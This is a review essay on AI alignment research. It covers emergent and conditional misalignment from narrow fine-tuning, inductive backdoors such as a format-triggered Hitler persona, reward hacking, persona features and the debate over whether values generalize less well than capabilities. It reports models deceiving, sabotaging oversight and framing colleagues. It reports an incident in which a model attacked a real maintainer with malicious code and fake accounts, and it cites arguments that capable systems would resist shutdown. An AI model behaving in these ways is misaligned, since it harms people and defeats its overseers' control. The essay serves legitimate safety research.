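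These results are about capability. The network learns from examples of the best behaviour for a known goal, and the task description or demonstration specifies which goal applies, so the network never has to work out whether a reward was for red or for crosses. An agent could pass every test in the preference world and still misgeneralize in the red-cross mazes, where the reward is the only information about the goal.

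### Goals that are not sums

An additive rule can represent some goals that sound conditional. If red and cross are each worth 1, and the agent ignores anything worth less than 1.5, it will go only to red crosses. But an additive rule fails when one feature reverses the effect of another. For example, it cannot make an agent choose red crosses over red rings and also blue rings over blue crosses, because the first preference requires cross to be worth more than ring, and the second requires the opposite.

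Many important everyday rules have this form. Consider a robot that should take an object only if the object's owner agrees. If the owner's answer is just a feature of the situation, it adds the same amount to the value of taking the object and to the value of leaving it. The answer then doesn't affect the choice, so the robot either always takes the object or never does.

The robot could instead treat the owner's refusal as a feature of taking the object, with a value of −10. If leaving the object is worth 0, the robot leaves a pen worth 1, because 1 − 10 is negative. But it takes a watch worth 12, because 12 − 10 = 2. The designer wanted a refusal to rule out taking the object, whatever its value. If nothing in training was worth more than 10, the robot would have behaved exactly as the designer wanted until it saw the watch.

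Shah and colleagues' examples are the most direct evidence here on how agents learn such goals. A shield is worth collecting only if there are monsters, a tree is worth chopping only if enough others are standing, and a question is worth asking only if something is unknown. In each case the system first learned to act without the condition, or with too weak a version of it. The agents trained on 25-step games partly followed the condition, collecting fewer shields once the monsters were gone than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

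The same examples show that agents can learn a condition when they experience both cases where it holds and cases where it doesn't. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on longer games collected shields no more often than a randomly moving agent. The tree-chopping agent learned a sharp threshold at about seven trees. This agrees with the kernel theory, in which a model can learn that a cue changes the meaning of other features, but only if it has seen the cue with each of them.

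Schug and colleagues tested a different kind of non-additive goal. Each goal in their second grid world combined a maze, a target object, an action to perform on it and a quarter of the maze, and the agent had to get all four right. For example, one goal was to perform action 3 on the purple object in quarter 4 of maze 1. Hypernetworks again predicted the best actions for new combinations more accurately than the two standard methods. When training left out one of the quarters, the hypernetworks lost more accuracy than the other methods, which suggests that they had relied on the structure of the goals. But these networks, too, learned from correct behaviour for goals that someone else had chosen.

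None of these experiments varied a condition as systematically as Brown and Young varied colour and shape. Brown and Young acknowledge that their additive assumption suits objects made of independent features and may fail for goals with a more complex structure. Their method allows other assumptions, including the pairings in one of the rival models. However, they trained every agent to reach a fixed object whatever else was in the maze, so their data cannot show whether pairings would be enough to predict how an agent learns the condition "only if the owner agrees".

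## When do values trained into language models spread?

If a robot takes an object only with its owner's consent, its behaviour depends on a condition. Developers of language models care about conditions for a different reason. Some of their training data may contain bad behaviour, and they want the model to limit it to the situations where it occurred. A model that learns from examples to write unsafe computer code might change only how it writes code, or it might also change how it treats people in general, because the examples are consistent with both.

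### Two places to store a lesson

Almost everything a chat model writes shares one component, the character the model presents, which is normally a helpful and honest assistant. *Fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) can change that character, and the change then appears in every kind of conversation. Fine-tuning can also tie the new behaviour to one combination of context and answer, such as code and unsafe answers, in which case the behaviour stays limited to that combination.

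The cost calculation for kernel models gives a rough idea of which outcome to expect. Let a model's score for a bad answer be s + g, where s belongs to the character and g to the context, and let all the scores start at zero. Bad examples in a context raise its total to 1, and good examples hold it at 0. If all the features are equally salient, training on m contexts with bad answers and k contexts with good ones minimizes

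s² + m(1 − s)² + k·s².

The solution is s = m/(m + k + 1). In a context that training left out, the score is just s.

| Contexts with bad answers | Contexts with good answers | Score in a context with bad answers | Score in a new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.10 |

Training on bad answers about more subjects should therefore make them spread further. Adding good answers in other contexts should confine the bad ones without weakening them in the contexts where they were trained. Language models are not kernel models, so only the direction of these effects is worth testing.

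### From unsafe code to bad advice

Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can lead to broad harmful behaviour, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and published the result in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant did not mention the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

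The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20 per cent for eight selected questions and 6 per cent for 48 preregistered questions. Most of the model's answers were therefore still acceptable.

Two control groups helped identify the cause. One set of models learned from secure code written for the same requests. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control is more informative because the assistant's answers were the same as in the original insecure code training, and only its apparent motive differed. An assistant that gives a teacher the requested examples is still being helpful, so training on them was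 less likely to change its character.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers on the same subjects did not. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

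Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In separate runs, Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for writing insecure code or for giving incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written answer, so the model had no misaligned text to copy. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify and may draw on something the model already represents.

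Nadaf's experiments support the prediction about the number of subjects. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a fixed amount of bad data caused more broad misalignment when it covered four subjects than when it covered one. Neither the greater variety of the data nor the sum of the weight changes from separate subjects explained the whole increase.

Models differ greatly in how far the behaviour spreads. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding questions on the subject of the training data. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts left scores near zero.

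Size had no clear effect. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but this may not mean that newer models are safer. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method changed a smaller part of it than of the other models.

### Good data can hide the problem

If the effects of bad data spread through a shared character, training on good data might repair that character. Wang and colleagues trained a model on secure code after insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 small training steps, almost all the misaligned answers had disappeared. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, even though the misalignment had come from code.

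This recovery may be less complete than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very fast recovery at first, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the same models repeatedly.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious limitation by asking questions that resembled the bad data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if the dish contained fish and were safe otherwise. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but it gave some when the questions involved fishing or the sea. These answers went well beyond bad recipes, so the misalignment was still broad in content, though it appeared only in one context. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*.

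| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers to questions that resemble the bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three selected questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of good chat | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |
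| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

In the code experiments, the resemblance was superficial. The researchers repeated the ordinary questions but told the model to format its answers like code.

The second and third rows agree with the sketch, in which the number of contexts matters, not the number of examples in each. The model behaved well in ordinary conversation even when only a tenth of the data was good chat, and raising the share of insecure code from 20 to 90 per cent made little difference to GPT-4o in either setting. In GPT-4.1, however, the misalignment rate on code-like questions rose from 31 to 43 per cent. The remedies also reduced misalignment in contexts that resembled the bad data, which the sketch does not predict.

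The sketch may also explain why some mixtures fail to confine the behaviour. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect health advice, so the subject did not indicate which kind of answer the model should give. Broad misalignment appeared when a quarter of the advice was incorrect. In the fish recipes, by contrast, one ingredient perfectly separated the good examples from the bad.

The conditional pattern is in one way worse for developers than the unconditional one, because it is harder to detect. Real training data usually contains a few bad examples among many good ones, and a model trained on that mixture passes standard tests. A tester who does not know what distinguished the bad examples has little idea which questions would reveal the problem.

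### A character built from harmless facts

The training examples do not have to be individually bad. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues. The training data contained about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. Each biographical answer was harmless and would suit many people, but together the answers pointed to Hitler.

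The 90 examples shared a distinctive answer format. With that format, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 often identified itself as Hitler and became broadly misaligned, but without it the model called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally. The same model therefore showed both patterns. Within the format, a few facts about taste and biography spread to identity and values, which the examples had not mentioned. The character appeared only with the format because ordinary examples without it taught the model to remain an assistant.

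### Does a stated reason change the lesson?

The teaching examples showed that the reason given for an answer can change what a model learns from it. *Inoculation prompting* uses this effect. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected, for example by telling the model to answer trivia questions wrongly for this exercise. The model can then produce the wrong answers by following the instruction, so training pushes it less towards dishonesty. Developers leave the instruction out when they release the model.

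Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation worked on ordinary questions, but the instruction often became a trigger. They inoculated ten copies of GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona, and in nine of them the persona almost disappeared when there was no instruction. When they restored the instruction, the models identified themselves as Hitler nearly every time, compared with 31 per cent of the time for models trained without inoculation. Some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, as did some unrelated ones that shared a few words with the original.

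These results suggest that the models had partly attached the behaviour to the wording of the reason rather than its meaning. Someone who understood the reason would not take an instruction to avoid strange characters as a cue to adopt one. But the results varied widely. With one instruction, some copies never adopted the persona and others adopted it 90 per cent of the time. A differently worded inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

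Two changes to the training data made the reasons work better. The first was to train the model on bad answers it had written itself under the instruction. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong trivia answers, harmless variants of the instruction no longer caused misalignment. The exact instruction caused it in 11.6 per cent of answers, compared with 21.6 per cent when GPT-4.1 learned from another model's answers. The same approach helped one of two other models substantially, but not the other.

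The second change added written reasoning to the final answers in the examples. This also reduced conditional misalignment but did not eliminate it. This may be because the reasoning explicitly ties the wrong answer to the instruction in every example, so the model relies less on inferences about character to account for the answer.

### Cheating on programming tasks

All these bad examples were artificial. A more natural source of bad examples is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward through a loophole, such as by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

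*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. Some models got a description of the loopholes in the prompt, along with a request not to use them. Others learned about the loopholes earlier, from about 70,000 invented documents such as news articles and blog posts. All four models in the first group learned to cheat under most training settings, and so did the two Olmo models in the second group.

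The effects on other behaviour were inconsistent. One of the most misaligned models, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, had an average misalignment rate of 12.8 per cent across six tests, but most of that came from a single test in which it framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time. On questions like those in the original study of insecure code, only 2.5 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In a third set of runs, which combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned than before.

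Wang and colleagues found a similarly uneven spread. A model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Deception and sabotage are more like cheating than praise for dictators is. The training may have generalized through a smaller component of the model's character, such as a willingness to deceive whoever checks its work, without changing the rest.

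Golechha and colleagues also noticed that some models planned an honest solution in their written reasoning and then cheated. This happened more often when training penalized departures from the original model, and broad misalignment also tended to be lower in those runs. The researchers suspect that these models had memorized the trick. A memorized trick would be tied to cheating on programming tasks and have little effect elsewhere.

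### Is the shared component a character?

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on the model's activity on pretraining text. Then they compared the average strength of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked the thousand that had strengthened most.

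A rise in a feature's activity does not show that the feature causes anything, so Wang and colleagues also tested each feature by *steering*, which means adding its pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. Ten features had especially strong effects. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in their main comparison from every aligned one, so researchers have tried to use such features as early warnings of misalignment.

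Their explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker. A reckless or mocking speaker is more likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening that character helps the model fit the examples of bad advice, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely to appear.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar changes in other models. Training on bad advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role play and attempts to get around a model's restrictions, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. However, most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment, so the change of character was only part of what the models learned.

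The measurements also show less unity than the word "character" implies. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm feature produced factual errors. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had the same misalignment rate on the usual eight questions. In 68 per cent of pairs, the change in at least one kind of behaviour differed by more than 0.20 on their scale. Averaged over their eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the usual questions but increased discrimination. A character seems to have parts that training can change separately, just as the value of a red cross is divided between its colour and its shape.

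### Why the general lesson can be easier

A shared character explains how behaviour can spread, but not why training would produce it rather than a narrow lesson. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the general solution was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Hao and Andrews note in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* that related work found the general solution also fitted the narrow data better. In the sketch, this would happen if the character were more salient than the pairing of a context with an answer, so that a small weight on the character had a large effect.

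Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they used more test questions, and in most of their experiments broad misalignment grew as the model fitted its training data more closely.

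The search varied only the schedule, and the data still contained only bad advice. The conditional models show that training can produce narrower solutions when the data includes good behaviour in other contexts. So models tend strongly to learn a general lesson when the examples don't contradict it, but a modest amount of contrary data can override this tendency.

### Rival explanations

Nadaf contrasts two accounts of why the lesson spreads. On the *inference* account, the model treats bad answers as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating, and updates a representation it uses for every subject. On the *accumulation* account, training changes whichever weights help with the narrow task, without any such inference, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour.

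Nadaf gave a Qwen model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one dangerously reckless and one cautious. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay largely in the same few directions. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model that had not been trained on bad data produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

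This is good evidence that the shared directions existed before fine-tuning and can cause misalignment. It does not show why training used them, because blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which left nothing to spread. Another result counts against a simple version of the inference account. Nadaf's own fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, but 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after training on the same code with an educational purpose. This is the reverse of the original finding.

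A third explanation, that fine-tuning erases earlier safety training, is at most a partial one. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues show that training a model to stop refusing requests in one field can also cause broad misalignment. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the normal version. If fine-tuning only undid the training that followed pretraining, misaligned models should also resemble the pretrained model question by question, but Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3.

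*An Emergent Mirage* raises a fourth possibility, that part of the effect comes from surface features of the data and from how researchers measure the effect. Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, and a grader may mistake confused answers for malicious ones. Domingues and colleagues measured competence separately and found that two of their eight models had lost more than five percentage points, including the one with the highest misalignment score. The other models lost much less and most of them still became misaligned, so lost competence does not explain the effect in general.

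Domingues and colleagues point out that the explanations are hard to compare because each rests on experiments with different models, data and tests. The most useful next experiment would block the persona directions but let the model learn the narrow behaviour in another way. If the behaviour still spread, that would be evidence against the persona account. Repeating the experiment on models with and without safety training, with answers of matched length, would also test the other two explanations.

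### From answering questions to acting

Developers want good behaviour to spread, for instance from conversations to long agentic tasks, where a model uses software tools with little supervision. An incident in July 2026 produced unusually detailed evidence about this kind of transfer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. To measure the model's full capability, the testers gave it internet access and turned off some of its safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure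 the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

Throughout the attack, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether believing this explained the model's actions. They started from the model's summary of its work just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs the model then continued the task with simulated tools, and in others the researchers asked it directly whether the attack was within scope and whether it would harm anyone.

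After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it carried on with the task, the statements made no difference, and it attacked in every run even with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Models other than Mythos 5 also showed the gap. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause real harm. The size of the gap depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

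When these models know that an act is harmful, they seem to refuse it more reliably in conversation than in a long task. This resembles how language models got the two-step questions wrong even though they knew both facts. Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion when asked, but it often did not address the question unprompted. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm.

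Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models made when they did consider whether the maintainer was real. All 15 were arguments that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, often took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Carelessness alone should have produced some errors in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the pattern as motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusion that allows it to continue.

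The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may generalize less well to difficult, long tasks than to direct questions, but they did not have the training details needed to test this. The replays were simulated, so another possible explanation is that a model noticed this while using the tools and attacked for that reason. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized simulations too often.

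The one encouraging result has the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in these replays, but it mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be taking an alignment test, and models that suspect this generally do not attack. Its good behaviour may therefore depend partly on whether the context looks like a test, much as the misaligned models' bad behaviour depended on whether the context looked like code.

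## Do values generalize less well than capabilities?

Mythos 5's hacking skills carried over to a long task, but its judgement about harm did not. Some researchers have long expected this kind of split, in which an AI system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its *alignment*, meaning its tendency to try to do what its designers want, does not. Others expect alignment to carry over further than capabilities.

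### Why skills might carry over further

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that very different kinds of training teach a system the same general ways of thinking, because predicting text, playing games and writing code all reward accurate beliefs and workable plans. Soares compares these ways of thinking to a well that a system can slide into from many starting points. The goal they serve is a "free parameter", and no similar well draws the system towards the goal its designers intended. Soares therefore expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which capabilities suddenly start to generalize far outside the training data but alignment does not.

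Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes the difference to feedback in *AGI Ruin* (2022). A false belief leads to wrong predictions, and training corrects it. A goal that fits the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere causes no errors in training, so training doesn't correct it. In the red-cross mazes, an agent that misjudges distances repeatedly loses reward because it takes longer to reach the cross, while an agent whose goal is red things in general loses no reward for having that goal.

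Feedback on beliefs also continues after training. If a model misunderstands a programming language, its programs crash, which gives it a reason to correct the mistake whatever the programs are for. A tendency to flatter people produces no comparable error, so even a model that detects this tendency in itself can only evaluate it by the values it already has.

Critics reply that developers choose the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and can penalize flattery just as they penalize false statements. They can do this only in the situations they include in training. Capable behaviour lowers the loss on almost any task, even a badly designed one, but aligned behaviour lowers it only where the examples or rewards measure alignment, and can raise it if raters prefer flattery to honesty. Developers therefore have to train values deliberately in each kind of situation, and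 they have done so unevenly. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), current safety training concentrates on short interactions and so does little to shape how models behave over long ones.

The main analogy on this side is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and it did so by giving them desires for things like food and sex. Sex and reproduction went together then, like red and cross in the mazes. People later used their intelligence to separate the two with contraception, which let them satisfy the desire without reproducing. Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, considers evolution too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, but he does draw the lesson that people created the new situation themselves. They invented the contraceptives, ice cream and video games that their old drives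 then responded to. A system that makes discoveries on its own would likewise create options that its trainers had not anticipated.

Soares also expects that greater capability will damage alignment directly. Developers may train a system to let them switch it off, but being switched off interferes with almost any goal, and a system that reasons better is more likely to notice this. Noticing it gives the system a reason to resist, which works against the training.

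### Do values have too many exceptions?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise a similar worry, but their argument applies even when the intended behaviour fits the training data better than any alternative, so it does not require a gap in coverage like the one in the mazes.

One argument that values generalize less well than capabilities starts from the claim that human values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions. No experiment establishes this, but developers' own documents are consistent with it. For *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues began with a list of 211 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. After removing duplicates and values that they could not test in a single episode, they still had 66. But a long list does not show that its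 items are hard to learn, since language models rarely misspell words even though English spelling also has many exceptions.

The argument also works only if a simpler rule fits most of the training data. Game-playing agents have found such rules. The CoinRun agents, for example, learned to go right instead of getting the coin. For the values of language models, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say only that it is reasonable to expect shortcuts among thousands of pages of specifications.

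Training must then sometimes favor the simpler rule even when it fits the data slightly worse. Singular learning theory proves that Bayesian learners do this, but only until they have enough data. The only evidence offered from ordinary training is Carroll and colleagues' experiment, where the simple solution was the one that generalized, so favoring simplicity can help generalization as well as harm it.

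Their last step concerns compression, which makes a model small enough to run on a phone or a robot by removing some of its weights or storing them less precisely. Compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity, so it might push a model back towards the shortcut. They cite general surveys of compression techniques here, but report no experiment testing whether compression damages values more than skills.

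Skills also have exceptions, so complexity alone cannot explain why values would generalize less well. The difference could be how often training tests the exceptions. The rarer an exception is, the more examples a Bayesian learner needs before it prefers the accurate solution. Almost every sentence of ordinary text tests spelling, but very little text tests whether a model would turn down a profitable fraud in the middle of a long task. The argument from complexity therefore depends on Yudkowsky's argument about feedback, and is strongest for values whose exceptions training rarely tests.

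Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also point out that a little further fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, which suggests to them that safety training creates only shallow structures. But showing that values are more fragile than skills would require teaching a skill just as briefly and then trying to remove it the same way. They acknowledge that researchers know little about how different kinds of structure compare.

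### The case for the opposite view

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, starts with *reward models*, which developers train on human judgements to score a language model's answers. A reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a language model. If such a small addition is enough, the language model must already contain most of what judging requires. Millidge thinks language models learn this in pretraining with almost no extra effort, because people write about their values all the time.

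Judging an outcome also tends to be easier than achieving it. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want well before they can get it. Millidge adds that a system can handle uncertainty about what is good by treating any outcome it is unsure about as bad. It will miss some opportunities but will generally do fine. There is no equally simple way to handle uncertainty about how to achieve an outcome.

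Preferences could generalize further than abilities. Byrnes, who is mostly a pessimist, illustrates this optimistic point by noting that he opposes super-plagues but has no idea how to make one. One commenter on his review argues that goals built from concepts generalize further than goals built from sensations, and that the human desires in the evolutionary analogy are mostly built from sensations.

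The coverage grids show why this might work. In pretraining text, the concept of harm occurs together with medicine, money, war, friendship and thousands of other subjects, so its coverage is wide and connected. A value that uses the concept could inherit that coverage and apply to a newly invented weapon as soon as the model understood what the weapon does. An agent that learns from scratch in the red-cross mazes has no such concept to build on, so its failures may be weak evidence about language models.

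However, a value does not automatically generalize as broadly as the concept it is based on. A reward model that adds a single layer to a language model is an additive rule, because it computes a weighted sum of the language model's features. If its training examples cover too few combinations, they leave the weights undetermined, like the split between red and cross. Caution helps only if the system detects its own uncertainty, and an agent that has learned to value red things would detect none when it encounters a red ring.

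Liu and colleagues trained four base models on 49 values, one value at a time, and measured how each model's behaviour changed in situations where two values conflict. The similarity of two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The similarity of the model's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted this better, with a correlation of up to 0.45. Values do seem to share parts, but comparing their descriptions does not show which ones. One study that Liu and colleagues cite found that training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

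### Knowing what a value requires and being moved by it

Both sides expect capable models to understand human values, but they disagree about how easily training can connect that understanding to action. Soares assumed in 2022 that models would learn to answer moral questions as well as any others. This did not reassure him, because a system can know what people value without caring about it. Millidge concedes that he does not fully understand how training instils values in the part of a system that acts without planning.

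Interpretability research suggests that values and capabilities are at least partly separate inside current models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares two directions in a model's internal activity, one that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and one associated with refusing. In GPT-OSS, the first direction separated the requests very cleanly, but its cosine with the second was only 0.16, where 1 would mean the directions were the same and 0 that they were perpendicular. So the model represents harm largely in a form that its refusals do not use directly. The first direction could still influence refusal indirectly, because later layers can turn one pattern of activity into another.

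Reading about good behaviour also seems to have less effect than practising it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about aligned AI changed its behaviour on tests close to the documents. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the model scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. OpenAI found elsewhere that reinforcement learning that rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic domains could make models more robustly aligned. The two results fit the idea that text teaches a model what a value requires and reward makes the model act on it, though neither experiment tested this directly.

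A little arithmetic shows how a model could fail without any gap in its knowledge. Suppose it recognizes harm perfectly everywhere and scores a harmful action as

score = benefit − w,

where w is the weight it gives to harm. It acts if the score is above zero. Training has raised w to 1 in every context it covered, so the model rejects an action with a benefit of 0.7. In a new context, only the part of w that belongs to harm in general still applies. The cost sketch for fine-tuning gave that part as m/(m + 1) after training in m contexts.

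After training in one context, the score in a new one is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the model takes the action. After training in four contexts, the score is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, and it does not. The model predicts equally well in both cases that the action is harmful. For a value to carry over to new contexts, the training data has to include many contexts in which harm affects the reward. Pretraining data includes harm in many contexts, but the harm doesn't affect the reward in them.

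### When one consideration should cancel another

In this sketch, a large enough benefit outweighs any reason against acting, even in contexts that training covered. That is appropriate for a drawback such as a delay, which a big enough saving can make up for, but not for an owner's refusal, which should cancel the reason for taking an object.

The earlier robot gave a refusal a value of −10, a pen a value of 1 and a watch a value of 12. A second robot instead multiplies an object's value by zero when the owner refuses. Leaving the object is worth 0.5 to both robots, because it saves time. In a new setting where only a share t of the lesson about refusals carries over, the first robot values a forbidden object at v − 10t and the second at v·(1 − t), where v is the object's value without a refusal.

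| Share of the lesson that carries over | Adding robot, pen | Adding robot, watch | Cancelling robot, pen | Cancelling robot, watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (t = 1) | leaves it | takes it | leaves it | leaves it |
| t = 0.8 | leaves it | takes it | leaves it | takes it |
| t = 0.4 | leaves it | takes it | takes it | takes it |

The cancelling robot is the only one that ever leaves the watch alone, and it does so only when more than 95 per cent of the lesson transfers. The adding robot needs less than half of the lesson to leave the pen alone. If real models behave similarly, values that should override other considerations need to transfer much more completely than values that are only weighed against them. This difference would matter most when the temptation is large, and average scores on easy cases would not reveal it.

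Models can learn conditions of this kind. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studied models that could complete tasks by permitted means or profit by breaking the rules. It reports that training on the tasks alone increased both permitted work and profitable violations. With safety training, violations fell on new tasks and stayed low when the researchers reworded the permissions or narrowed their scope. When the researchers widened the permissions, the safety-trained models used them and did almost as much real work as models without safety training. A model that had only learned to avoid risky actions would not have used the wider permissions.

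This is good evidence that capability and a conditional value can carry over together, though the new situations differed only modestly from training. One new scenario changed the names, documents and tools but kept the same mechanics and the same meaning of permission.

### What would count against each side?

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) made one of the most direct comparisons so far of how skills and safety generalize, in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They rewrote text in an unfamiliar form that kept its meaning, taught models to work in that form, and tested both their skills and their safety. GPT-4.1 mini's scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by less than 10 points between ordinary text and the new form, but its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 13 to 74 per cent. The rate rose from 2 to 43 per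 cent for Gemini 3 Flash, which learned the form only from examples in its prompt, and from 0 to 12 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. Flattery and stereotyping also became more common in the two models tested for them.

There were exceptions. A Mistral model gave unsafe answers about 80 per cent of the time in both forms, and a Qwen model lost nearly all its ability to solve arithmetic problems in the new form.

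The results favour Soares's side, but the models did not practise skills and values equally in the new form. In the cleanest version of the experiment, a Llama model practised ordinary tasks in the new form but saw no harmful requests in it, so its training combined that form with problem-solving but never with refusal. Unsafe answers stayed at 2 per cent on ordinary text but reached 40 per cent in the new form. Other fine-tuning runs included some harmful examples, which widened the gap.

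Researchers could run a fairer test by leaving a skill such as arithmetic out of the practice in the new form, as well as refusals, and checking which carries over. If arithmetic carried over and refusals did not, values would indeed generalize less well. If both failed equally, the gap that Li and colleagues measured would be mostly due to what the practice covered.

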